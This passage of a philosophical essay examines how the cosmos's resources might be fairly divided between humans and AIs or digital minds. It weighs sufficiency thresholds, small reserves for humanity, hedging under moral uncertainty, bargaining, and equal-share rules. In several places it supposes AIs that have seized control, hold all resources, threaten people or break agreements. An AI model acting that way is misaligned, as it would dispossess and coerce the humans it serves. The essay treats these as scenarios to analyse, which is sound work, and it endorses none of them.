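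The drawback of Shields's reply is that it leaves the size of humanity's share open. He accepts that his view is only part of a theory of justice, and says that some principle applies above the threshold without saying which. Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, describes this as agnosticism about inequalities above the threshold, as opposed to indifference. A philosopher may reasonably be agnostic, but someone dividing up the cosmos still has to decide who gets the resources above the threshold.

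Nielsen also objects that critics rely on outlandish numbers to make indifference look bad. Shields answers that if the negative thesis is true, even a massive inequality should not matter, so doubting that one could exist is no defence. The cosmic case gives Shields some support, since a gap of one star to 10^20 is physically possible. But that is a gap in holdings, and Nielsen's doubt is about numbers that represent how well off people are. The AIs' lives might not be better to anything like the same degree.

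Casal proposes replacing the negative thesis. Need can excuse taking things that one should otherwise leave alone. Thomas Aquinas, for example, held that a starving man may take another's food. Once everyone has enough, need no longer provides that excuse, so Casal argues that people who have enough cannot justify further damage to nature and other species by citing human needs.

By the same reasoning, AIs with ample resources could not justify harming humans or Earth by appealing to their own needs. The reasoning offers less support for a human claim to unclaimed galaxies, because humans would also have enough and could not appeal to need.

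Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, gives sufficientarians reasons to accept an upper limit on holdings as well as a minimum. An upper limit would stop AIs from keeping everything above the human threshold, but another principle would have to determine who got the surplus.

### If a longer life always takes more

Food is a satiable need. Casal points out that once a hungry stranger has eaten enough, more food brings no nutritional benefit. Years of life seem different. MacLean (2024) observes in *Longevity* that the desire to live is one of the few that do not diminish as we get more of what we want.

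If medicine ended ageing, how long people lived would depend on how much energy they had. Someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The poorer person would eventually die for lack of resources that the other still had. If people need whatever keeps them alive, perhaps no amount is enough.

One solution is to limit the length of life that people can claim. Crisp's intuition was that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being, even in a universe with trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth. The "fair innings" argument in health ethics is similarly that everyone should have the chance of a normal span of years. But once doctors can treat ageing, there is no fixed normal span. Eighty years may sound generous only because few people today live much longer in good health. Even if we accepted an eighty-year limit,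 it could at most justify not setting aside extra stars for older people, since cutting off their food would still be killing them.

MacLean separates what people want for themselves from what society should pay for. He sees no reason to think a society in which fewer people live longer is better than one in which more people live shorter lives. He concludes that countries such as the United States and Britain cannot justify spending healthcare resources on extending the normal lifespan. His argument is a good reply to someone who wants a galaxy to support a longer life when other people could live there. But it gives humans little security if AIs can fill the galaxy with digital minds.

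A sufficientarian could also define the need as a rate. Nobody needs next century's energy today, so people might have enough if they were guaranteed a steady supply for as long as they lived. For a population that did not grow, one carefully managed star would cover the first 10^24 years. This reply makes the claim to a longer life much less demanding in practice, but it does not entirely remove the problem. Stars that AIs burn in the meantime cannot be used later, so anyone who wanted to extend the guarantee beyond one star's worth of fuel would have to set the extra fuel aside early on.

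Shields thinks that even insatiable reasons can produce a threshold. He imagines one reason that gets weaker the more of a good someone has, and another that always has a weight of 5. At some point the first reason drops below 5 and the second becomes decisive. That point can mark where someone has enough.

To apply this to lifespan, suppose our reason to provide a person's nth century of life has a weight of 100/n, so the first century has a weight of 100 and the twentieth a weight of 5. If the AIs' reason to use the same resources always has a weight of 5, people have enough at about 2,000 years. These weights are invented, but any reason that weakens towards zero would eventually fall below the AIs' constant one.

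However, this method makes the threshold depend on how much the AIs' use of the resources matters. If it mattered twice as much, people would have enough at 1,000 years, even though human needs had not changed. Sufficiency was appealing partly because it let us work out what humans were owed without comparing their claims with anyone else's. If the good in question is an endless life, this method requires that comparison, and the result starts to resemble a fair share.

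### When digital minds do not have enough

The positive thesis applies equally to humans and to digital minds with morally important interests, which can also lack what they need, such as electricity or protection against deletion. If the AIs that control most of the cosmos were rich while huge numbers of other digital minds were poor, the rich AIs would owe the poor ones enough, and humans living above the threshold might have to contribute.

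That obligation could have no limit. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (Widerquist, 2010) argues that the minimum turns into a maximum if helping people below it always comes first. Rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will always push some people below the minimum, so a society would have to spend all its discretionary resources on harder and harder cases, leaving nothing for anyone to consume above the minimum.

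Digital minds could produce the same result by multiplying. If 120 of them can live on the 2,500 watts that one human uses, as in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, each needs about 21 watts. Starting from a single digital mind, the population would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth after 53 doublings, and all the starlight within reach after about 150. Well before that, there might be no surplus left for humans or for the richest AIs.

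If there were not enough for everyone, how humans fared would depend on how the theory prioritized those below the threshold. Shields lists Frankfurt among the supporters of a headcount rule, which aims to get as many people as possible to the threshold. In Frankfurt's medicine case, all ten patients needed the same dose. Humans among digital minds would be like patients who each needed 600 units when everyone else needed five. A headcount rule would put humans last, because the resources needed to save one human could save 120 digital minds.

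Casal notes that sufficiency is attractive partly because it avoids a problem with utilitarian and prioritarian principles, under which vastly more numerous future people could "outvote" us and demand enormous sacrifices. But it avoids this problem only while those others have enough. If they are deprived too, a rule that goes by numbers would again let them outvote humans.

Setting a threshold for such different minds is also difficult. Crisp considered a contented dog whose welfare is 3 and a thousand humans who are in considerable pain but each have a welfare of 6. If the threshold is 5, giving the dog better biscuits takes priority over relieving the humans' pain. Simple digital minds could likewise be perfectly content but unable ever to reach the threshold, so they would always have a claim to resources that did them little good.

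One could instead judge each being partly by the life its own capacities make possible, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan does with his notion of fortune. The contented dog would then be doing well. But a mind capable of far greater happiness than any human might count as badly off even if its life was better than the best human life. Humans could therefore lose out to very limited minds under a single standard for everyone, or to super-beneficiaries under a standard that rises with capacity.

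Sufficientarians can avoid the most extreme results by weakening the duty. Shields denies that removing a tiny disadvantage below the threshold always outweighs a large benefit above it. Wendt requires the property system to secure enough for everyone only if it can do so without defeating the purpose of property. With these limits, humans would not have to give up everything above the minimum to support an endless supply of new minds.

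But the same limits would apply to what AIs owe humans. If AIs may stop helping when it takes too many resources, the beings that need the most support are the most likely to go without, and humans could need 120 times as much as anyone else. The right not to be killed would still protect people, but only those who already exist.

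## Is a tiny fraction a reasonable compromise?

A duty to help that lapses when it requires too great a sacrifice can still require a very small one. AIs that controlled every reachable galaxy could give humanity the Milky Way and lose only about a billionth of the available starlight. Several writers think a split like this would be a reasonable compromise, even between parties who disagree about what AIs owe humans. They suggest giving humanity anywhere from the Milky Way alone to one percent of all reachable resources.

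### From one galaxy to one percent

Nick Bostrom suggested a one-galaxy share for humanity in *Superintelligence*. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes and attacks the passage in his blog post *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). Bostrom was considering an AI whose makers had told it to work out what is morally right and do it. If the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might turn everything it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. Human brains generate pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die.

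Bostrom's alternative was to spare a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. By his count, a hundred billion other galaxies would still be used to maximize pleasure. He admitted that people who prefer this outcome do not always put moral permissibility first, but thought they could still give morality great weight.

Bostrom and colleagues later turned the idea into a general condition called epsilon-magnanimity, named after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. A future meets the condition if it satisfies resource-satiable values (those that need only limited resources) whenever doing so takes a minute fraction of the total. This includes values with little support, as long as the only objection to them is the resources they would use.

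Foreign aid illustrates the reasoning. A poor state that gives 0.1 percent of its income does little more good than one that gives nothing. But if a state is so rich that 0.1 percent would give everyone on Earth an excellent life, giving that much rather than nothing matters enormously, and raising the share to 10 percent perhaps matters much less. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its recent size, five percent of it could pay every human $40,000 a year. They argue that in such a world, ensuring that the powerful are not completely selfish matters more than making them as generous as possible.

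This supports a minimum above zero but doesn't establish how large it should be. It also applies to everyone with a satiable value, not only to humans. If 10,000 groups each needed 0.01 percent of the endowment, satisfying them all would use up everything. Some AIs might also object to how humans used their share. An AI that cared about animals, for example, could oppose a galaxy of factory farms however little starlight the farms used.

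Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: A gives humans everything, B gives super-beneficiaries everything, and C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, C is about 99.99 percent as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, they suggest, C may be more than 90 percent as desirable as A, because digital minds would make far more wealth possible than exists today. So before anyone knows who will prevail, it seems attractive to make both A and B less likely in exchange for a better chance of C.

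The online essay *Stratified Utopia* (2025) proposes dividing the cosmos between two kinds of human values. What it calls mundane values, such as raising children or going to parties at the weekend, mostly concern the world near Earth and can be satisfied with limited resources. Exotic values, such as maximising total well-being, are always better satisfied by more resources, wherever those are. The region around Earth would go to mundane values and the distant galaxies to exotic ones. The essay estimates that one percent of the cosmos would satisfy mundane values 99 percent as well as all of it would. The author puts the chance of anything like this happening at about 5 percent, but an unlikely division can still be reasonable. The same division could be made with AIs that want as many resources as possible in place of the exotic values.

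### Would humans get most of what they want?

The 99.99 percent figure is a simple proportion, because a total utilitarian values the last galaxy as much as the first. The 90 percent figure depends on how quickly extra resources stop improving human lives.

To test it, suppose that benefit follows the logarithm of power, so that every tenfold increase in power helps people equally. Count humanity's present energy use, 2 × 10^13 watts, as zero benefit, and count the whole endowment, taken as 10^20 Suns, as 100 percent. Then

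benefit = log(share / present use) / log(endowment / present use).

The endowment is 1.9 × 10^33 times present use, and the base-10 logarithm of that number is 33.3. A 0.01 percent share is 10,000 times smaller, so its logarithm is lower by 4, at 29.3. Dividing 29.3 by 33.3 gives 88 percent, which is close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure. An endowment of only 10^18 stars would give 87 percent.

Other curves lead to very different answers, and the table compares three of them with the logarithm. On the curve that levels off, each doubling of power halves the gap between the benefit people have and the most they could have. On the square-root curve, people need a hundred times the power to get ten times the benefit. On the linear curve, doubling the power doubles the benefit.

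| Share | Levels off | Logarithm | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 99.99% | 12% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| The Sun's whole output | almost 100% | 40% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| The Milky Way | almost 100% | 73% | 0.003% | 0.0000001% |
| 0.01% of the endowment | almost 100% | 88% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% of the endowment | almost 100% | 94% | 10% | 1% |

If benefit levels off early, Earth is enough and policy C gives humans far more than they need. If benefit is linear, policy C gives them one ten-thousandth of the possible benefit. If benefit grows with the square root of resources, so that each extra watt helps less than the one before, they still get only 1 percent. The 90 percent figure therefore holds only if returns diminish about as fast as they do on a logarithmic curve, or faster. The 99 percent that *Stratified Utopia* predicts from a one percent share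 requires returns that diminish faster still.

The logarithmic figures also depend heavily on the zero point, and there is no obvious way to choose it. It cannot be zero power, because the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative. For a 0.01 percent share, the formula simplifies to 1 − 4/L, where L is the number of factors of ten between the zero point and the whole endowment. If the zero point is the Sun's whole output, so that people count only what they have beyond it, L is 20 and the formula gives 80 percent. If it is the Milky Way's output, L is about 9 and the result is a little over 55 percent. To reach 90 percent, L has to be 40, which puts the zero point at about four megawatts, the power that some 1,500 people use today.

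Comparing gains avoids this difficulty, so it supports the compromise better than any percentage of a maximum does. Going from Earth's sunlight to 0.01 percent of the endowment raises the logarithm by 25.3, and going from there to the whole endowment raises it by another 4, wherever the scale's zero is set. Suppose people with logarithmic preferences already had the 0.01 percent and could gamble it for the whole endowment, keeping only Earth's sunlight if they lost. They should accept only if their chance of winning was above 86 percent.

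Whether human preferences are logarithmic in resources depends on what people want. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* expects us to have far more cosmic resources than we could use to improve the lives of everyone now alive. *Stratified Utopia* imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger than expected, and reports that the part of its author that looks forward to the weekend does not care. The essay concedes that introspection about something so remote may be unreliable.

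*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) argues for a curve much closer to linear. It responds to a scenario in which the wealth people hold when advanced AI arrives helps determine how many galaxies they own forever. The essay accepts that bigger mansions soon stop mattering, but argues that extra years of life may continue to matter, since the number of years a person can live grows roughly in proportion to their energy supply.

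Suppose the eight billion people now alive divided policy C's share equally, stored the hydrogen from their stars and fused it as they needed it. At today's average energy use, and setting aside whether matter lasts that long, each could live for about 10^40 years, compared with about 10^44 if they had the whole endowment. The number of years rises in proportion to the resources, but the benefit does so only if each extra year is worth as much as the one before, which may not be true for someone who has already lived 10^40 years.

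In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists other wants for which extra resources need not lose their value. People might want ever more copies of themselves, collect galaxies just to own them, or try to outdo a rival's galaxy-sized works of art. Forethought also points out that as people get richer, they shift their spending towards the wants for which extra resources lose value most slowly.

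A very faint want of this kind could eventually outweigh all the others. For example, benefit could equal the natural logarithm of power plus a billionth of a billionth of the power itself, with power measured in multiples of present use. Nobody alive today would notice the linear part. With the whole endowment, the logarithm would be about 77 and the linear part about 2 × 10^15, so policy C would give people only 0.01 percent of the possible benefit. Shulman and Bostrom can reply that they were describing an ordinary human perspective, and that few people now long to own galaxies. That is a fair answer about the desire to own galaxies, but wanting to go on living is one of the most ordinary human wants.

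### The good that a reserve gives up

The happiness sacrificed to preserve humanity looks small only as a percentage. Häggström objects that choosing between a universe of hedonium and the same universe with a Milky Way preserve affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies cannot excuse the choice. Within our galaxy, the choice might be between 10^24 thriving beings and 10^45 even happier ones. He says picking the smaller number would be far worse than every immoral act anyone has committed on Earth. He likens Bostrom's talk of fractions to justifying a murder by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are still alive.

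Policy C gives up much more than Bostrom's preserve does. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the endowment could support about 10^35 human lives, or 10^58 or more digital minds. One ten-thousandth of it could support 10^31 human lives or 10^54 digital minds. Reserving that share for humans means forgoing about 10^23 digital minds for each human life.

The objection succeeds against someone who is certain of total utilitarianism and free to choose either policy. The comparison with murder is weaker, because a murderer takes a life from someone who already has it, whereas on many moral views a being that never exists has lost nothing. The comparison improves if the digital minds already exist and need the Milky Way's energy to go on living. Häggström says he shares Bostrom's intuitive preference for the preserve, but he disputes that anyone who acts on it is giving great weight to morality.

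Percentages do matter when the outcome is uncertain. A total utilitarian sees comparatively little value in policy A, and so should prefer the certainty of C to any gamble between A and B in which the chance of B is below about 99.99 percent. If holding out for B carried even a one in 5,000 risk of ending up with A, accepting C would be better. But this argument gives a utilitarian who is sure to get B no reason to be generous.

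### Hedging against moral error

AIs could be sure of winning and still be unsure whether total utilitarianism is true. Shulman and Bostrom note that, depending on how one handles moral uncertainty, it might favour giving super-beneficiaries everything, even for someone who thinks this is unlikely to be the best use of resources. They find it more plausible that it would favour setting something aside for existing humans, even for someone who thinks it would probably be better not to.

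Suppose an AI gives total utilitarianism a 1 percent chance of being true and otherwise believes that only the eight billion people now alive matter. If it simply counts lives, policy C gives up 10^54 lives on the utilitarian view. A 1 percent chance of that loss is an expected loss of 10^52 lives, which is far more than eight billion, so the AI would choose policy B because of a theory it considers almost certainly false.

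It could instead put both views on the same scale, with 0 for each view's worst policy and 1 for its best. On the utilitarian view, B scores 1, C scores 0.9999 and A scores roughly 0. On the human-centred view, A scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores 0.9, if Shulman and Bostrom are right. Where p is the probability that utilitarianism is true, the expected scores are

A: 1 − p

B: p

C: 0.9999p + 0.9(1 − p).

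C beats both alternatives whenever p is between about 9 percent and 99.99 percent, so an AI would have to be extraordinarily confident to justify leaving humans nothing. But this result depends on the benefit curve. If human benefit is linear, C scores only 0.0001 on the human-centred view, and no value of p makes it better than both alternatives.

According to *Stratified Utopia*, several other approaches to moral uncertainty also lead to a split, including bargaining between theories and an imagined parliament in which delegates for each theory vote. An AI that followed only the theory it thought most likely would not split anything, so with 51 percent confidence in utilitarianism it would choose B.

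A utilitarian will repeat Häggström's objection that a common scale hides how much more is at stake on the utilitarian view. But if raw stakes decide the matter, even a very improbable theory can override the others if its stakes are large enough. An AI reasoning this way would have to abandon utilitarianism as soon as it thought of a theory with even larger stakes. Some limit on how much the stakes count therefore seems reasonable, though it need not put every theory on exactly the same scale.

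Humans have reason to hedge too. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) warns that insisting that our own norms come first, whatever the consequences, may be "objectionable and unwise". If humans are wrong to think that their own interests matter most, policy A would be the catastrophic mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues offer two more reasons for epsilon-magnanimity that don't depend on doubt about which theory is true. First, many people with a stake in the future would rank such an outcome higher. Second, anyone who wants to be generous, or merely to "not be a complete jerk", has reason to bring it about. Generosity is a good motive for giving, but it doesn't establish that the recipient has a claim to the gift.

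### The value of variety

Even AIs certain that only well-being matters might keep humans if they cared how it was spread among different kinds of beings. Ordinary prioritarianism would not be enough, because under that view replacing one happy human with ten much happier digital minds would still be an improvement.

Group prioritarianism gives extra weight to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. The more total well-being a group has, the less any further well-being for that group adds to the value of the world. Suppose a town can create a reserve where the last 100 polar bears would each enjoy 5 units of well-being a year, or build a shopping mall on their habitat, giving 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall would produce twice as much well-being, but many people would save the bears. Thomas Aquinas similarly argued that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels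 are not necessarily better than an angel and a stone.

To see what share this implies, suppose digital minds get k times as much well-being from resources as humans do, and each group contributes the square root of its total well-being. If humans have a fraction x of the endowment, the value of the world is proportional to

√x + √(k(1 − x)).

This is greatest when x = 1/(k + 1). If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient, humans should get about 0.1 percent. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, the human share should be about 0.01 percent, as in policy C. With Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio of 120, it would be about 0.8 percent.

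The match with policy C depends on the choice of the square root. With logarithms, the best division is half each, however efficient the digital minds are. With a ratio of 10,000, humans should get about 4 percent if we use fourth roots, but only a trillionth if we raise each group's well-being to the power of three quarters. Caring about variety therefore gives AIs a reason to keep humans but does not determine how much to set aside for them.

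It is also hard to decide what counts as a group. If humans and digital minds are all one group, the theory favours whatever produces the most well-being, and if every individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Humans do badly either way. They also do much worse if there are many kinds of digital minds. With 10,000 equally efficient kinds, each 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the square-root rule gives humans one part in 100 million. That would still be about a trillion stars, but far less than they would get under policy C.

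### What humans could trade

Both sides can gain from a compromise, even if neither doubts its own view or values variety. Forethought calls an exchange a "moral trade" when one or both parties make it to improve the world as they see it. In one of its examples, most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority builds its utopia in the Milky Way, the utilitarians receive all the other galaxies, and each side gets something very close to the best future it could imagine.

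Different attitudes to risk also make trade possible. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Bill's preferences over space resources are closer to linear than Beth's, so he can insure her by taking on more of the risk in return for more resources on average. Humans who benefited less and less from additional resources would be in Beth's position. They could give up a small chance of owning everything in return for a secure share, and AIs with linear preferences would be willing to take the other side of the trade.

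*Stratified Utopia* describes a simple bargain. Two parties each start with half of the nearby resources and half of the distant ones. One values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the other has the opposite preferences, so each starts with resources it values at 50.5. If they swap so that each gets all of the resources it prefers, both have 100. The swap is also John Nash's bargaining solution, because it maximizes the product of their gains.

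But if AIs already hold everything, they start with 101. Giving humans the nearby resources would leave the AIs with 100, so they lose from any deal in which humans have nothing to give in return.

Humans would need little leverage to change this. If refusing a deal carried more than about a 1 percent risk of losing everything, the AIs in this example would do better to give up the nearby resources. Under Policy C, they would give up so little that a risk of just over one in 10,000 would be enough. Humans might pose such a risk while AIs still depended on them for power stations or chip factories, but probably not for long afterwards.

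Forethought identifies several conditions under which moral trade works badly, including when both sides want as much as they can get and neither values what the other wants. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but of different gods, and no single act can honour both. Either could strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Humans who wanted endless life might have the same problem trading with super-beneficiaries, since each side would want the same energy for a different set of minds.

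Threats are another danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat animals. Bob would then be worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gave in. AIs could use the same tactic on people who care about other humans. Trade can also fail if a few parties hold all the power, because most moral views would then have nobody to bargain for them. It can fail, too, if a majority bans something that only a minority values.

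Some people want incompatible things for the same place. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* imagines one person who sees wild nature as a pit of suffering and another who would find living in a world managed by AI torture. The author replies that people who worry most about suffering usually care about the whole cosmos, so Earth would matter comparatively little to them, but admits to having no good answer for someone who cannot accept any suffering on Earth. AIs with that view would not be satisfied with 99.99 percent of everything if the remainder included Earth.

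The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought notes that a settlement reached today might give people most of what they want by satisfying the wants that taper off quickly as people get richer. Once people were very rich, those wants would already be met, and the rest could be much harder to satisfy. Humans therefore have reason to bargain early, when they would have more to offer and be easier to satisfy.

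An early agreement would also bind minds that did not exist when the parties made it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be permissible to enforce a compromise that looked attractive beforehand if digital minds might later have better uses for the human share. They think it could be, and point out that societies already protect minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Whether the AIs would keep the agreement is a separate problem, and distance makes it harder. In an example from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, millions of years could pass before one galaxy's trading partners learned that it had cheated.

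Humans who waited until they had no leverage might get nothing from a bargain, but they could still have a right to a share as a matter of fairness.

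## What is a fair share when AIs are claimants too?

Judging whether humans have received a fair share requires a rule for dividing resources. The rule could give every human and every AI an equal share, or give half to humans and half to AIs. It could also favour the minds that would benefit most, respect what each side already holds, or compensate humans for the danger that building AI exposed them to. Depending on the rule, humanity could get almost everything or less than humans need to stay alive.

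Equal division has the simplest argument, which is that nobody made the stars. Left-libertarians think that people own themselves but that natural resources belong to everyone on equal terms. They read Locke's phrase "enough, and as good" differently from Wendt, taking it to entitle everyone to an equal share of unappropriated resources and no more (Kogelmann 2018, *Enough and as Good*). The philosopher Hillel Steiner, for example, argues that people who take more than an equal share should pay for the excess into a global fund, from which everyone can draw equally.

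### An equal share for every mind

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against the principle that two beings with the same functioning and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If equal status means an equal share, a digital mind should get as much of the Sun's power as a person.

If N claimants split the Sun's output equally, each would get 3.8 × 10^26 / N watts. The eight billion people now alive would each have about 5 × 10^16 watts, more than 2,000 times what all of humanity uses today. With 1.5 × 10^23 claimants, each share would be 2,500 watts, the present average use per person. A population of eight billion that doubled every year would reach that number in about 44 years.

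Suppose that digital minds need 20 watts each, roughly what a human brain uses, and multiply until they use the Sun's whole output. There would be about 1.9 × 10^25 of them, and an equal share would be 20 watts. A human body alone uses about 100 watts, so people would starve on an equal share.

A larger endowment would not increase each share, because with 10^20 Suns there would be 10^20 times as many minds, each still getting 20 watts. If claimants multiply until resources run out, an equal share is just enough for the least demanding claimant to survive.

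Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem for an equal basic income shared with digital minds. Paying according to benefit would make things worse for humans, because money that buys a person one more day might buy a digital mind a year. They think avoiding this outcome would take some combination of restricting how fast digital minds reproduce and favouring humans over beings with at least equal status and greater need.

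Mathers disagrees in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020). Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people consider this unfair discrimination. A state could likewise pay humans more than digital minds because humans need more to survive.

The arithmetic supports this reply, because humans would be so few compared with digital minds. Keeping eight billion people at today's average energy use would take about five parts in 10^14 of the Sun's output. If 1.9 × 10^25 digital minds split this equally, each would give up about a trillionth of a watt, which it could do by pausing for less than two microseconds a year. Each would give up even less if there were more of them.

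The comparison with disability benefits is limited, though, because those benefits bring disabled people closer to the standard of living that others already have. A person with 2,500 watts would have 125 times as much power as a digital mind at subsistence, and might live far better. Need justifies the first hundred watts, and the energy to grow food, much more easily than it justifies air travel.

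Mathers also points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will need fewer resources than people. An AI chip in a data centre today can draw 700 watts or more. If digital minds needed 5,000 watts each, they would have to stop multiplying while every human still had twice the present average. But the human brain supports a mind on 20 watts, and engineers would have a very long time to match it.

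Counting the claimants is also difficult. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. If each copy is a new person, an AI could multiply its claim by copying itself, and could run the copies slowly to save power.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss this problem in voting. One solution, from the economist Robin Hanson, is to give slower minds less voting power, but this favours minds that can afford to run fast. Another is to make voters split their vote with any copies or children they create, so that no lineage gains influence by multiplying. If the second rule were applied to resources, it would fix each lineage's share from the start.

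### Half to each people

Giving half to humanity and half to AIs applies the same idea to two lineages. If AIs made more copies of themselves, they would only divide their own half into smaller pieces. Counting peoples this way has some precedent. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, the same as India, though nobody thinks this entitles Tuvalu to as much land.

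The drawback of splitting resources equally between humans and digital minds as groups is the inequality between individuals. If digital minds outnumbered humans a trillion to one, the average human would have a trillion times the average digital mind's share. People choosing a rule without knowing which kind of mind they would be could expect to be digital, so they would have little reason to accept this one.

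Bostrom and colleagues appeal to actual ignorance of this sort. Since nobody yet knows who will create advanced AI, or where, most parties have reason to agree now on a scheme for sharing the gains. But people alive today know they are human, so their uncertainty gives them much less reason to insure digital minds than to insure one another.

As with group prioritarianism, the result depends on how many groups there are. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ more from one another than a human differs from a cat, so they might count as many groups. If there were 9,999 digital peoples, humanity's equal share would be 0.01 percent. Humans could respond by counting each nation as a separate group. An even split between humans and AIs makes most sense if each acts as a single side and they agree on terms before either has multiplied.

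Humans would do badly if bargaining power set the terms, because in this scenario the AIs hold the power. Shulman and Bostrom note that some contractarian theories, which base justice on what parties would agree to, might entitle humans to a large share while they were much more powerful than digital minds. But they worry that weighting claims by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". A right to favour one's own kind is also a weak basis for humanity's claim, because AIs could claim the same right.

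### Benefit and need

Shares could instead depend on how much each mind benefits from its resources. One version gives more to minds that benefit more. Another aims to make everyone equally well off, so it gives more to minds that benefit less.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka's version of left-libertarianism points towards equal well-being. In his view, people may take unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. Someone who needs a wheelchair can therefore claim more than someone who does not. Peter Vallentyne has defended a similar view. If humans need more energy than digital minds to live equally good lives, this kind of rule gives humans a larger share.

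To compare the rules, take Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, in which a digital mind gets 120 times as much life from a given amount of energy, and suppose that well-being rises in proportion to power. With r digital minds for every human, humanity's fraction of the total is

weighted by benefit: 1 / (1 + 120r)

equal well-being: 120 / (120 + r).

The last column of the table divides one Sun's output among eight billion people and a trillion times as many digital minds.

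| Rule | One digital mind per human | 10,000 per human | A trillion per human | Watts per person in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per head | half | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 47,500 |
| Half to each people | half | half | half | 2.4 × 10^16 |
| Weighted by benefit | 1 in 121 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 120 trillion | 400 |
| Equal well-being | 120 in 121 | 1 in 84 | 1 in 8.3 billion | 5.7 million |

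When the two populations are the same size, humanity gets less than one percent under one rule and more than 99 percent under the other, and both results follow from the same difference in efficiency. As digital minds multiply, their numbers matter more than the choice between these two rules. Equal well-being would still give people more than equal shares would, because even in a solar system full of 20-watt minds, each human would get about 2,400 watts.

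A familiar problem with equalizing well-being is that it gives larger shares to those who are harder to satisfy. An AI could design minds that needed a whole star to be mildly content, and these minds would have a larger claim than humans.

Both versions also require comparing the well-being of very different minds. Mathers doubts that some minds could feel more intense pleasure than others, since it is hard to explain what would make one mind's pleasure stronger. Shulman and Bostrom note that methods designed to weigh every mind's preferences equally might count a digital thermostat as much as a complex mind.

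Mathers also objects that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, yet list rapid copying as the first path to creating super-beneficiaries. A huge population of digital minds would probably have more total well-being than humanity does, but that would not show that any one of them, or even all of them together, got more well-being from a given amount of resources than humans do.

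It matters for fairness whether the claimant is a single mind that could make enormous use of a galaxy, and so has one very strong claim, or a trillion digital minds with an ordinary claim each. Philosophers disagree about whether the claims of many individuals can be added together.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man getting painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable. By the same reasoning, digital minds should not let humans starve to avoid microsecond pauses, however many minds would have to pause.

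Scanlon's reasoning protects humans much less when each digital mind has as much to lose as a human does. If the same power could keep either one human or 120 digital minds alive, the individual claims might be equally strong, and Scanlon allows us to choose between equal claims by counting them. The human's claim would be stronger if the digital minds could share the loss so that each lost only a little, and they probably could, by all running slightly slower.

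### Compensation for risk

People could be entitled to a share, regardless of need, because creating advanced AI puts them at risk. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds superintelligent AI, she shares the risk of catastrophe, so fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

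They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activities, especially where nobody could compensate them after the harm. Nobody can pay the girl if she dies, so the payment has to come in the futures where she survives.

If the risk of death was 10 percent and a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, each person would have a claim to $1 million. The claims of eight billion people would total $8 quadrillion, about 100 times the world's economic output in 2017. No one could pay this today, but the Sun gives off enough energy in less than a fifth of a millisecond to produce that much output at the present ratio of energy to output.

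"Commensurate" could also mean that each party's share of the gains matches its share of the risk. Under that reading, if people alive today had borne all the risk and digital minds came into existence only afterwards, humans would get everything. Bostrom and colleagues ask only for a reasonable degree of compensation for everyone who is alive at the transition or could be harmed by it, which might well include some early digital minds.

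It is less clear that AIs would owe this compensation. An AI that seized control would itself have put people at risk. But an AI does not choose to be built, and its makers would be the ones who had gambled with the girl's life. AIs could still owe something if they inherited their makers' gains.

The argument best supports a payment to each living person. People born later could inherit the payment, but they would not have borne the original risk. And if AI gave the girl a cure for ageing, she might already have received more than enough to make up for the risk. Bostrom and colleagues caution that making innovators pay for the risks they impose, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful work.

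### What humanity already holds

If each side kept what it already had, humanity would keep Earth. People have also walked on the Moon and sent machines further out, but no human has been near another star. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from acquiring territory in space by use or occupation. If that rule lapsed and the first to arrive could keep what they found, distant galaxies would go to whoever sent the fastest probes, most likely the AIs.

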